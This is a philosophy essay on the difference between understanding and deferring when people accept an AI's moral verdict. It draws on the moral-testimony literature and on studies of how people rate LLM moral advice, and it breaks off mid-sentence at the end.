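# Telling Understanding from Deference When People Accept an AI's Moral Verdict

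## What is the difference between accepting a moral verdict and understanding it?

People take many of their moral beliefs from others, such as parents, priests and newspaper columnists. Philosophers use the term moral testimony for someone's word that a moral claim is true, offered as a ground for believing it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer moral questions too, usually with reasons. Researchers call an AI system that people consult on such questions an artificial moral advisor. Someone who reads its answer and agrees may be responding to the reasons or may simply trust the AI, and it is hard for others to tell which.

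Suppose you promised to sell your uncle your old laptop for $200, and a stranger online now offers $300. You ask an AI what to do. It answers that you should keep the promise, because your uncle relied on it and a better offer does not release you from it.

You show the exchange to two friends, Paul and Ruth, and both agree that you should keep the promise. Paul agrees because the AI said so and he thinks it is generally right about this sort of thing. Ruth agrees because she sees the reason for keeping it. Your uncle made his plans relying on your promise, and a promise that any higher bid could cancel would be of little use to him.

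A verdict is a judgment that a particular act is right, wrong, permitted or required, such as "You should keep the promise." An endorsement is a statement of agreement with a verdict, whatever the agreement rests on, so Paul and Ruth both endorse this one when they say they agree with it. Paul's acceptance is deferential, since he holds the verdict because the source gave it. Ruth's rests on understanding, since she sees for herself how the reasons support the verdict, which is also called uptake of reasons. Both may be right about the laptop, and both may even know that they are right, so the difference between them is not accuracy.

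### What keeps the belief in place

The philosopher Robert Howell gives the account of deference that best fits this case. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), he imagined an app that answers ethical questions the way a map app gives directions, and asked what would be wrong with using it. He defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of someone's believing it. "Sustaining" is the more important condition. If a person asks for advice and, on hearing it, sees the reason behind it, the advice prompted her belief but does not sustain it, so Howell does not count this as deference. Ruth is therefore not deferring, even though she might never have thought about your uncle's plans if the AI's answer had not mentioned them.

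A person can also go from having her own reasons for a verdict to deferring to someone else. In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz describes a person who has her own reasons for thinking it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. She talks to a professional ethicist who agrees with her, and is so dazzled by the ethicist's sophistication that she loses track of those reasons. From then on, she believes the claim only because the ethicist does. Her verdict stays the same, so anyone who asked for her opinion before and after the conversation would notice no difference. The same could presumably happen to someone who consults an AI only to confirm what she already thinks.

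Under Howell's definition, a person can defer to his own past self. Howell imagines someone with amnesia who discovers that he used to think abortion wrong and readopts the belief for that reason alone. A milder version must be common, in which people understand a verdict when they accept it but later forget the reasons. If Ruth remembers next year that she once decided the promise was binding, but can no longer say why, she will be relying on her earlier judgment.

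Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief. He might wear whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming a view on whether it looks best. Similarly, you could keep the promise because the AI recommended it and have no opinion on whether you had to. An endorsement is a statement about what one believes, so deference in belief is the kind at issue here.

Howell describes several ways a person can rely on others for moral beliefs. They can rely on someone else's knowledge of the plain facts, such as how much certain animals suffer, and take a moral stance as a result. They can ask a priest to weigh values they already hold, using the priest as a kind of moral calculator. Or they can adopt a new value on the priest's word.

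The laptop argument includes a factual claim, that your uncle relied on the promise. Ruth has never met your uncle, so she has to take someone's word for that. This doesn't count against her understanding, because she herself takes the moral step from his reliance to your obligation. Paul takes that step on trust. A third friend might see that the reliance and the $100 both matter, and defer to the AI only about which matters more.

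### Telling and showing

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, explain the difference between the two ways of learning with an example adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice. Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He can tell Sonja, who believes him because she trusts him, or he can point at the window so that she turns round and sees the rain. Either way she ends up knowing that it is raining and has the same reason to stay in. Rahij acts as an authority when he tells her, but only directs her attention when he points. They call the second way of learning "inspiration", though "uptake of reasons" is the plainer name when the person comes to see an argument.

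The two kinds of belief respond differently to evidence that the source is unreliable. If Sonja believes it is raining only because Rahij said so, and then learns that he likes to play tricks, she has reason to doubt it. If she has looked out of the window, his tricks give her no reason to doubt it. Philosophers call information that removes the support for a belief a defeater. Suppose you discover that the chatbot gives its moral verdicts more or less at random. Paul no longer has a reason to think that you should keep the promise, but Ruth still does. Now suppose instead that your uncle bought a different laptop last week and forgot to mention it. This bears directly on Ruth's reason, but it bears on Paul's only if it would change the AI's answer.

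Showing can work even when the source is unreliable or not serious. In another example from Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, Rahij has a running joke in which he tells Sonja, a biologist, that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai conclude that a person can learn something moral from a language model's output even if the model neither believes it nor is sincere about it. By contrast, a belief held out of deference rests on the source's word, so it is only as reliable as the source.

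On the other hand, people can learn much more by being told than by being shown, because what they can learn by being shown is limited by their own knowledge and patience. Nobody alive can check who the last Byzantine emperor was, and most people will never study enough physics to confirm why the sky is blue. So deference is an ordinary and mostly sensible way to learn, though whether morality is an exception is a separate question.

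The distinction is less clear with an AI than in the window example. An onlooker could say whether Rahij pointed or told, but the AI's answer about the laptop gives a verdict and an argument in the same sentence. How it affects a reader depends on the reader's stance, not on the wording alone. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai make a related point about design. A pointed question ("are you sure you want to order steak?") can work as an instruction from an authority, and a flat assertion can make someone think if she treats it as something to grapple with.

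Paul can also defer on the argument itself. He may accept "because your uncle relied on it" as information from a source he trusts, and repeat it when anyone asks. He then believes the verdict and believes that this is the reason for it, without seeing how the reason supports the verdict. Moral understanding means grasping why a moral claim is true, not just knowing that it is, and it brings abilities that Paul may lack, such as judging a similar case correctly.

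### When the two mix

Few people are likely to be as pure a case as Paul or Ruth. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) describe a friend who advises you against an expensive downhill mountain bike, reminding you that you want it only for a flat, paved five-mile ride to work, where it would be slow and uncomfortable. You might change your mind purely because you see that this is right, or partly for that reason and partly because you trust your friend's opinion. The paper, crediting Howell, calls deference partial when the source's word is one of several grounds for the belief. Some philosophers would reserve the word "deference" for cases where testimony overrides every competing reason. On that stricter usage, you would not be deferring in the mixed case, but you would still be relying on your friend, and how much you do so is what matters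 for telling you apart from Ruth.

Psychologists who study persuasion make a similar distinction between "central" considerations about the issue and "peripheral" cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. People commonly respond to both at once.

A natural way to measure partial deference is to ask how much of the belief would remain without the source's word. The friend who saw that reliance and money both mattered, but let the AI decide how to weigh them, would probably be undecided without the AI, so her belief depended heavily on its word. But this measure doesn't work for someone who sees the argument as clearly as Ruth does and also trusts the AI as much as Paul does. Either ground would be enough to sustain her belief, so when only one is removed, it seems to have contributed nothing.

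### Why the difference matters for AI

People tend to like what AI systems write about morality. In an early test, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), US adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's explanations of why acts were or were not wrong above university students' explanations on most measures, including trustworthiness and intelligence.

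Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared a model with a professional ethicist in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The details come from a news report, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first of two studies, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. They rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. The advice came from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". GPT-4o scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance.

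The phrase "perceived moral expertise" in the journal title is closer to what ratings can establish than a claim that the AI has superior moral judgment. The researchers went some way toward that claim in a preprint, where they wrote, as Scientific American reported, that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

The raters may have had several reasons for their judgments, but trust in AI was not one of them, because nobody had told them that an AI wrote any of the advice. Some may have followed the reasoning and found it good. Others may have held the verdict before they read anything. One of the acts in the study by Aharoni and colleagues was a robbery at gunpoint, which few people need help to condemn. Raters may also have reacted to how a passage sounded. The Decoder reports that the researchers' text analysis found more moral and more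 positive language in GPT-4o's advice than in Appiah's, which could explain part of GPT-4o's lead. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). Trusting a passage because its author sounds wise is also a form of deference, even when the reader doesn't know who the author is.

People judge the same words differently when they know the source, or think they do. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed people dilemmas from "The Ethicist" with advice from Appiah and from GPT-4, and asked which advice was more useful. Participants picked the AI's advice 53.7% of the time when the sources were hidden. A different group, who saw who had written what, picked it 46.8% of the time. The advice was identical and the researchers assigned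 people to groups at random, so the seven-point difference comes from the label.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also found that people agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. This evidence is weaker because participants guessed the source, and disliking a justification may lead someone to guess that a machine wrote it. In both studies the AI label went with lower agreement, so neither showed anyone deferring to the AI. But if a label can lower agreement while the reasons stay the same, people's agreement partly expresses their attitude to the source.

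None of this means that the models reason badly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old, and researchers can assess a model's moral reasoning without the public's ratings. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write the kind of marking guide that philosophers had written for 100 moral dilemmas, listing what a good analysis should consider. The guides by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers' guides contained. This is evidence about the models, and it would be just as good if everyone who read their advice agreed with it for Paul's reason.

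Even a large number of people agreeing with an AI's verdict does not distinguish people like Paul from people like Ruth. According to Landes, Francis and Everett, earlier experiments on AI persuasion measured how far people moved towards the AI's position but did not ask whether they were deferring or weighing the reasons.

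## What does it take to understand why a verdict is right?

Most philosophers who write about moral testimony would say that Ruth has moral understanding and Paul lacks it, though he can get moral knowledge by trusting a reliable source.

In *Moral Testimony* (2013), her survey of the debate, the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills rejects the argument that nobody can know a moral claim without access to the reasons that make it true. She points out that she can grasp the claim "that remark was unkind" without knowing why the remark was unkind, and if she can grasp it, a trustworthy person can pass it on to her. The debate would hardly make sense if such knowledge were impossible. Philosophers ask why it seems odd to rely on a friend's word about whether eating meat is wrong, and this is puzzling because you could gain knowledge that way.

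According to Jones and Schroeter (2014), Hills accepts that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons too, although Tobias Steinig denies it. If Hills is right, Paul could know the AI's reason as well as its verdict and still lack Ruth's understanding.

### Hills's six abilities

Hills developed the best-known account of what is missing, starting with *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She explains the grasp of reasons as a set of abilities. In the laptop case, someone who understands the verdict can do the following:

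1. **Follow an explanation that someone else gives.** Ruth reads that your uncle relied on the promise and sees how this bears on whether you may sell to a stranger.
2. **Explain the verdict in her own words.** She might say, "He's counting on that laptop, so you can't start auctioning it now."
3. **Draw the conclusion from the reason.** If she had heard about the promise, your uncle's plans and the $300 but not the AI's verdict, she would still have concluded that you should probably sell to your uncle.
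4. **Draw the right conclusion in a similar case.** You have agreed to drive a friend to the airport, and then someone invites you to a party at the same time. Ruth concludes that you should drive your friend.
5. **Supply the reason when she has only the verdict.** If the AI had answered "Sell it to your uncle" and stopped there, she could have said why.
6. **Supply the reason for the verdict in a similar case.** Told that you should miss the party, she can say that your friend is depending on the lift.

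Hills calls having these abilities "cognitive control". In a passage quoted in Kenneth Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2015), she says that someone who grasps how a reason supports a claim can manipulate the relationship between them. In her survey, Hills compares understanding to practical know-how. She thinks that testimony usually does not pass on moral understanding because, like swimming, it takes practice. Emily Sullivan disputes the comparison in *Understanding: not know-how*. She agrees that understanding why involves abilities such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, but thinks that people use the same abilities in ordinary knowledge.

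Some of these abilities are easier to imitate than others when an AI has given its reasons. Paul can recall the reason when given the verdict, or the verdict when given the reason, because the AI supplied both. He can also reword the explanation without having thought about it. A case about a trip to the airport is harder for him, because the AI never mentioned it.

### Sliwa: understanding is more knowledge

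In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding why an act is right requires no special state of mind. On her view, a person has this understanding if and only if they know enough about why the act is right. Amber Riaz also holds, in *Moral understanding and knowledge* (2014), that moral understanding is a kind of knowledge.

Sliwa makes her case with an example of Hills's. Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. Suppose Mary is right. Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong, but she can't say what follows for animals kept in better conditions, or for fish. Hills concludes that Mary grasps the reason while Eleanor only accepts it. Sliwa replies that Eleanor just knows less. Mary knows that farms can be cruel by crowding animals, feeding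 them badly or taking away their young, and which of these happen. Eleanor knows only that farming is cruel in some way.

Sliwa measures how much someone knows by which possibilities they recognise and can exclude, because counting facts is a poor measure. A doctor and a layperson ask a physician why their friend died, and he tells them it was small cell lung cancer. Both can now exclude a car crash and a heart attack, but only the doctor can also exclude the other types of lung cancer, because the layperson has never heard of them. The doctor has therefore learned more, although both heard and believed the same words.

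The laptop verdict could also have several explanations. Perhaps you should keep the promise because the buyer is family, or because people will stop trusting you if they find out, or because the stranger might never pay. Paul has heard that the reason is that your uncle is relying on the promise, but he may not have considered whether you would be free to sell if the buyer were a neighbour, or if nobody would ever know. Ruth can exclude these other explanations, so she can tell which changes to the case would matter. Hills thinks this ability is part of understanding, whereas Sliwa thinks it results from knowing more. Both would expect Ruth to do better than Paul under questioning, so their dispute makes little difference to how one would tell Ruth and Paul apart.

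It matters more to whether an AI could give someone understanding just by telling them things. Sliwa discusses Stephen Grimm's objection that you could accept every step of a mathematical proof on trust and still not see why the theorem follows. She answers that he overestimates how easily words transmit knowledge. A listener can't exclude possibilities that she can't conceive of, so she often learns only part of what the speaker knows. But she can learn the rest if she is told enough. After many conversations over several weeks, for example, Eleanor could learn enough from Mary to understand why eating meat is wrong.

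How much someone must know to understand why a verdict is right depends on the context. Sliwa compares "understands" with "empty". A drawer with no junk in it is empty by household standards but not by those of a vacuum chamber. At dinner with other philosophers, she would claim to understand why smoking causes lung cancer, but she would not claim this at a convention of lung specialists. If she is right, no fixed amount of knowledge separates Paul from Ruth, and anyone checking people's understanding has to choose a standard.

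One of Sliwa's cases complicates the contrast between understanding and deference. Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend, and his friend is bound to ask what he thinks. He sees that his friend's well-being is a reason to be honest and that the risk to the friendship is a reason to keep quiet, but he can't decide which matters more. Someone whose judgment he trusts tells him the reasons for honesty are weightier. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands why he should tell the truth, even though he needed help with the step from the reasons to the verdict.

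Samir resembles the friend who saw that your uncle's reliance and the extra $100 both mattered but left the weighing to the AI. If Sliwa is right, that friend understands the verdict while still accepting it on the AI's word, so a person can explain a verdict well and still defer on the weighing that decides it. Defenders of Hills could reply that Samir has learned which consideration matters more in this case, but not why. If the same problem came up with a different friend and slightly different stakes, he might have to ask again. Their description of him seems better, at least until he can do some of the weighing himself.

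Working out a verdict for oneself is not enough for understanding either. In an example from Sliwa, Yasmin catches part of a documentary while driving and remembers little except that farming is cruel to animals. She infers for herself that eating meat is wrong, but she knows too little about farming for us to credit her with understanding.

### When telling is enough

Boyd distinguishes the information a person needs to understand something from the grasp of how that information fits together. A speaker can supply the information, but the listener has to see how it fits together. In easy cases, the listener does this just by making sense of the words. If a colleague tells you that she left home early because of construction on her route, you understand why she left early as soon as you take in the sentence. But most people would not understand why Russell's paradox is a reason to reject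 naive set theory, even after seeing the proof. Difficulty also depends on the person, so a chess master might understand a new defence from a description that a beginner could not follow.

Boyd applies the idea to morality in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, but orders cuttlefish. His sister tells him that he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart. He already has the moral reasons, so he can "slot in" the new information and understand at once why he should not eat them. The example is convincing, but Sascha needs his sister only for a fact about cuttlefish and takes the moral step himself.

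Boyd's other example is less convincing. Sarah knows why it is wrong to hit her sister but has never thought about her brother's suffering. She hits him, and her mother tells her that this is just as wrong. Boyd thinks Sarah now understands why hitting him is wrong, but would lose both the belief and the understanding if she came to distrust her mother's moral advice. But if Sarah has seen that hitting hurts her brother as it hurts her sister, her mother's unreliability gives her no reason to doubt that hitting him is wrong. If she would still give up the belief, she seems to have been deferring all along.

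A position between Hills's and Sliwa's builds on Boyd's split. In its example, Emily, a well-published ethicist, tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Hills would say that Peter knows why plagiarism is wrong but will not understand until he has thought it through. On Sliwa's view, he needs more knowledge, for instance of how plagiarism differs from copyright infringement. On the middle position, Peter understands as soon as he makes sense of Emily's sentence, provided he knows what stealing is and can connect it with passing off someone's words as his own. If he has no idea how anyone could steal words, he gains knowledge from her but no understanding, as would a young child.

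Explaining why a verdict is right can help someone understand it, but explaining more does not guarantee that they will. Emily could list every reason for and against plagiarism and explain how it can be theft when nothing material is taken. Peter could believe all of it because he trusts her, and still not see how it makes plagiarism wrong. Patients are often in this position with their doctors. They can know that acid reflux makes asthma worse, and accept the doctor's explanation of why, without understanding it.

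This seems the most plausible of the three positions, and Hills's view is close to it. She says only that testimony "usually" fails to pass on understanding, and in the later *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (2019) she distinguishes teaching that produces second-hand knowledge from teaching that produces first-hand knowledge.

The laptop verdict is an easy case, because almost every adult knows what it is to rely on a promise. So many people who accept it because the AI said so would also understand why it is right, and would answer questions about it well. Harder questions, such as how a hospital should allocate scarce organs, are more likely to separate people who follow the argument from people who accept the verdict on trust.

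### Understanding without words

Some people seem to understand moral matters they cannot explain. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest, caring and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to the features of the situation that make it right. If you ask her to explain, she shrugs and says that "it's just the right thing to do", or perhaps that it would be unkind not to help. On Hills's account, Julie falls short of understanding because she can't give explanations. Sliwa thinks this shows that the account is inadequate.

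Sliwa's main reason for thinking that people can understand a wrong without being able to explain it fully is that they can experience it first-hand. The word "stalking" entered common use only in the early 1990s. Before then, she argues, a victim could know quite well that someone was wronging her, and how, without being able to convey it fully to anyone else. It would be strange to say that an articulate bystander understood the wrong better than she did.

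Imagine that the person reading the AI's answer in the laptop case has a sister who once promised him her car and then sold it to a higher bidder. He says only, "You can't do that to him," and can't say much when asked to restate the argument. But he may immediately see that you should drive your friend to the airport, and notice features of a case that Ruth would miss.

The objection affects some of the six abilities more than others. Three of them require a person to explain something, but following an explanation and drawing a conclusion from a reason, in the original case or a similar one, do not. A poor explanation is therefore weaker evidence against understanding than a poor judgment about a new case. Conversely, some people explain ideas well but fail to see a connection when it goes against their interests or prejudices.

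In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?* (2024), Hills calls it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception. People can often see things they struggle to describe, so a perceptual account might more easily allow that Julie understands.

### Nobody understands why a false verdict is true

Philosophers usually treat understanding why as factive: you can understand why something is so only if it is so. Nobody understands why the sun goes round the earth, because it doesn't. Hills and Boyd both make truth a condition of understanding why a moral claim is true, and it follows from Sliwa's account too, because nobody can know something false. Not everyone agrees that understanding in general is factive. Boyd reports that Linda Zagzebski takes understanding to consist in grasping connections and exercising skills, neither of which entails truth, and that Catherine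 Elgin also has reservations.

Suppose the AI had given the wrong verdict and told you to take the $300, arguing that promises within a family are informal and your uncle can easily find another laptop. A careful reader could still explain the argument in her own words, extend it to a casual promise to a cousin, and defend it against criticism. She would seem to have every ability Ruth has. But on the usual view she does not understand why you may sell to the stranger, because selling to the stranger is wrong.

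Understanding why a verdict is right also requires having the right reason for it. Hills, as quoted by Sliwa, suspects that the six abilities together are enough for understanding, provided that the verdict is true and the reason in question really is why it is true. Someone who can fluently explain that you should keep the promise because the stranger might be a scammer has the right verdict but does not understand why it is right.

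Asking people questions can therefore show that they grasp an argument, meaning they see how its reasons would support the verdict if those reasons were good, but it can't show that the verdict is correct. If you already know that the verdict and the reasons are right, you can take good answers as a sign of moral understanding, but people who consult an AI about a dilemma are often unsure what the right answer is. Zagzebski might say that the reader who defends taking the $300 has understood something, but that would not make the verdict more likely to be true.

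Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether someone who is right by luck can understand why something is true without knowing why. In Hills's example, a school hands out wildly inaccurate history textbooks, and you get the only accurate copy. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills says that you understand why he was evil but don't know why, since you could so easily have had a different book. Sliwa denies that this is possible, pointing out that "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. She also cites studies by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people credit others with understanding more readily than with knowledge in cases of luck.

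Something similar could happen with the laptop. Perhaps you never told the AI about your uncle's plans, and it assumed that he had relied on the promise. If the assumption is true, Ruth's reasoning is sound but she is lucky to be right. She would answer questions about the argument the same way if the AI had been told, so her answers could not show that she was lucky.

### Matching abilities to checks

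We could test whether people who agree with a verdict understand why it is right by asking them to restate the argument, judge new cases, and answer objections. Hills's list of six abilities supports the first two tests but does not include the ability to answer objections. A person might have all six and still not know what to say to someone who insists that the promise binds you only because the buyer is family.

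Sliwa's account supplies what is missing. Someone who raises this objection is offering a rival explanation of the verdict, and to answer it you have to recognise that it could be true and have grounds for excluding it. Sullivan says that most of her colleagues accept the ability to answer questions as part of understanding. Boyd reports that Philip Nickel requires a person to be able to evaluate whether someone else who makes the same moral claim is justified in believing it. Nickel also requires acting on the claim when appropriate, which none of the three checks would test because they cover only what people say.

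| Ability | Account | Check that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Hills | Restating the argument, indirectly |
| Explain the verdict in one's own words | Hills | Restating the argument |
| Draw the verdict from the reason | Hills | None, once the AI has given the verdict |
| Draw the right verdict in a similar case | Hills | Judging new cases |
| Supply the reason for the verdict | Hills | Restating the argument, though memory may be enough |
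| Supply the reason for the verdict in a similar case | Hills | Explaining judgments about new cases |
| Recognise and exclude other explanations | Sliwa | Answering objections |

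## Is it a mistake to take an AI's word on a moral question?

On most subjects, Paul's way of forming a belief would be sensible. Philosophers disagree about whether morality is an exception, and relying on an AI raises difficulties that relying on a trusted friend doesn't.

### What is wrong with Google Morals?

Howell's imagined app, Google Morals, is a useful example because we can suppose we know it is reliable, which removes the most obvious worry. You ask whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, and it gives you an answer you have every reason to believe. Hardly anyone objects to relying on Google Maps, but many people, including Howell, feel that something is wrong with relying on Google Morals. He tries to explain the feeling without denying that there are moral truths or that some people know more of them than others.

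He thinks people should sometimes defer. Small children have to, sociopaths often should, and an ordinary adult should when they would otherwise run a serious risk of acting wrongly. But he claims it would have been better to reach the belief another way. In his comparison, someone who defers is like someone who uses a flathead screwdriver because they have no Phillips. They are right to use it, but a Phillips would have been better.

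Howell ranks ways of relying on others from the harmless, such as relying on them for plain facts, to the most troubling, which is adopting a new value on their word. Having a priest weigh your own values falls in between, and is worse if you don't know how he weighed them or which ones he used. Asking a chatbot a question can fall anywhere on this scale, and the user may not know where. The AI's answer about the laptop depends on an assumption about how much promises matter, and a user who accepts the answer may never find out whether they would have assumed the same.

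Howell's explanation is about virtue. A generous person gives to others, is glad to do it and believes she should, and each of these supports the others. A belief that comes from an app can be cut off from the rest of a person's character. You might accept, on the word of a friend who knows opera, that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work, and still feel nothing when you listen to it. Similarly, you could learn from Google Morals that you should give away more money and feel no inclination to do it. You might also fail to notice that the only good reasons for your new belief count against something else you believe.

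Howell doesn't think that a lack of understanding can fully explain what is wrong with moral deference. His character Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app for basic judgments, such as whether causing needless pain is bad, and reasons impeccably from the answers. Another character, Ursula, who is much like Sliwa's Julie, is good at doing the right thing but bad at explaining it. Howell thinks that Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks. Urkel's deference would also be hard to detect by asking him questions, because he could explain his verdicts and extend them to new cases as well as anyone, even though he took all his starting points from the app.

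Hills also objects to acting on borrowed verdicts because she thinks, as Sarah McGrath does, that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. You deserve credit for keeping the promise if you do it because your uncle is counting on the laptop. If you keep it only because the AI told you to, you still do the right thing, but your action lacks moral worth.

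Howell replies with an example of two people who learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said lying is wrong, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally seems to be acting for the right reason, even though her knowledge is second-hand. Sliwa goes further in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, arguing that an action has moral worth when the person's concern to do right and their knowledge that the action is right move them to do it. People can get that knowledge from someone else.

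Hills could answer that lying is wrong because of something other than its wrongness, perhaps the harm to the person deceived, and Sally may know nothing about that harm. So the disagreement is over whether it is enough to care about doing right, or whether one must also care about the particular things that make an act right. Paul could easily care about doing right without caring about those things.

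### The case for trusting a better judge

Enoch (2014) gives the most forceful defence of deference in *A defense of moral deference*. He argues that we have a duty to minimise our risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. If you know someone else is more likely to be right, relying on your own judgement increases that risk, and your mistake may harm other people.

In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen recounts an example from Enoch's own life in Israel. When fighting breaks out, Enoch gets swept up in nationalist feeling and regrets it weeks later. His colleague Alon takes a sober view from the start. Enoch concludes that in the next conflict he should adopt Alon's opinion, especially if he has to vote. It would be hard to tell the people affected by that vote that he preferred to make up his own mind.

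Enoch agrees there is something "fishy" about moral deference. He traces this to the emotions that usually go with moral judgments, which are about the particular thing that is good or bad, not rightness in the abstract. This is close to Howell's point about *Aida*, but Enoch doesn't think this concern outweighs the duty to avoid doing wrong.

Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that relying on others is no more problematic in morality than elsewhere. In one of her examples, a couple's parents have all offered money for the wedding, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer family for more. They suspect that their interests are affecting their judgment, so they ask a friend. Thinking harder might not help them, since the same interests would affect that thinking too. People also differ in skill. Someone who has often been the target of racist remarks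 may be better at recognising one, just as a doctor who has seen many X-rays is better at reading them.

Sliwa thinks the cases that make deference look bad are bad for other reasons. A man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is disturbing that he doesn't know the answer, but given that he doesn't, calling a sensible friend is the best thing he could do.

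Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, concedes more to the critics but reaches a similar conclusion. In his example, a poor cousin asks to stay with him during a job interview. His flat is tiny, so he can offer the floor, pay for a hotel, or ask a friend with a spare couch. He doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She says it doesn't, and he believes her without seeing why.

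Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better to understand. But suppose that he has tried and can't. Guessing or doing nothing wouldn't give him any understanding either, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to prefer them to deferring. This seems right. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, makes the related point that taking someone's word cannot reduce an understanding you never had, and that knowing something is true may make it easier to work out why. The post still allows that people generally should not settle for being told.

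Sreenivasan says that when someone could work out the answer but asks Gina anyway, the decision not to think is objectionable, and would be equally so if the person had guessed. He may be right about where the fault lies, but this does little to reassure anyone worried about AI advice. A chatbot is always available and will answer any number of questions, which makes it much easier to decide not to think.

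### How would you know that the AI is the better judge?

These defences apply only if you have good reason to trust the source, and there is a well-known argument that you can't have one. To find out whether an advisor has usually been right about moral questions, you need to know the right answers already, in which case you don't need the advisor.

Howell thinks you can find out whether a moral advisor is reliable even if you are a good judge of only some moral questions. You can test the advisor on those questions and, if it does well, defer to it on the rest. You can also take other people's word that it is reliable, as most of us do with scientists.

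Sreenivasan has a more careful version of the same idea. Anyone who has the concept of kindness knows that it is kind to help an old lady across the road. So you can notice that someone is unusually reliable in obvious cases like this, and then trust her about less obvious questions of kindness, because she probably uses the same abilities for both. He makes this claim for one virtue at a time, so a reliable judge of generosity may still be bad at weighing generosity against honesty.

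Paul could test the AI by asking it a range of moral questions that he can answer himself. If it did well, he would have some reason to trust it on harder ones, but how much depends on whether the same ability produces both sets of answers. We have long experience of how kindness works in people and much less of what makes a model's answers good. People have also written most about easy moral questions and agree most on them, so a model might answer those well without being good at the hard ones. Zhu and Lazar found that recent models list most of what philosophers think a good analysis should consider. This is better evidence about hard cases, although listing considerations is easier than weighing them.

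Taking someone's word on a moral question doesn't work when thoughtful people disagree about the answer, and Sliwa accepts this limit. Eleanor, for example, comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Sliwa thinks the friend's word is not good enough, because other, equally sensible friends would have told Eleanor the opposite. The same limit applies outside morality. If some experts call your painting a Monet and others call it a fake, you can't settle the matter by picking one expert.

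So the defence of deference is weakest where people might most want help from an AI. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), published in the journal *AI & Society*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov of the research group MINT argue that the way developers train models does not fix this. They examine three approaches:

- **Crowdsourcing**, in which developers draw on many people's moral judgments.
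- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback**, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer.
- **Constitutional AI**, in which developers write down principles and train the model to follow them.

Schuster and Kilov conclude that where reasonable people disagree, none of these gives anyone enough justification to believe the model's answer, or gives that answer enough political legitimacy. Their conclusion is understandable. If most raters preferred a certain answer about assisted dying, that is evidence only of their preferences, and a company that writes the principles has to take a side or avoid the question.

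Schuster and Kilov's conclusion seems right about the model's word, even though the training method is not the only possible evidence of reliability. People trust doctors without knowing how medical schools work, because doctors have a good record. But on a disputed moral question, nobody has an agreed list of right answers to compare with the model's. The model's arguments may still be good, and a reader can assess an argument about assisted dying without trusting its source. The conclusion also makes little difference in the laptop case, because almost nobody disputes that one should normally keep a promise.

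### Borrowing a verdict and keeping it

Knutzen thinks both sides are partly right, and he uses Howell's distinction between forming a belief and sustaining it to explain how. Suppose you tell him that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, and he believes it because you said so. If he then thinks it over and comes to see the reasons, nobody should mind how the belief began. But it would be disappointing if, twenty years later, your word were still his only reason. It would not be disappointing if he still relied on your word for how far arctic foxes travel.

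The best examples from defenders of moral deference involve decisions someone has to make soon. Enoch has to vote, but he can still think about the war afterwards. Knutzen therefore proposes a presumption against moral deference that gives way when you must act, the stakes are substantial, and you reasonably believe that someone else is better placed to judge.

He does not base the presumption on the value of understanding. If he did, people would have the most reason to think for themselves about questions they were likely to work out, and those with less education would have more reason to defer than philosophers do. He appeals instead to what it takes to participate well in morality:

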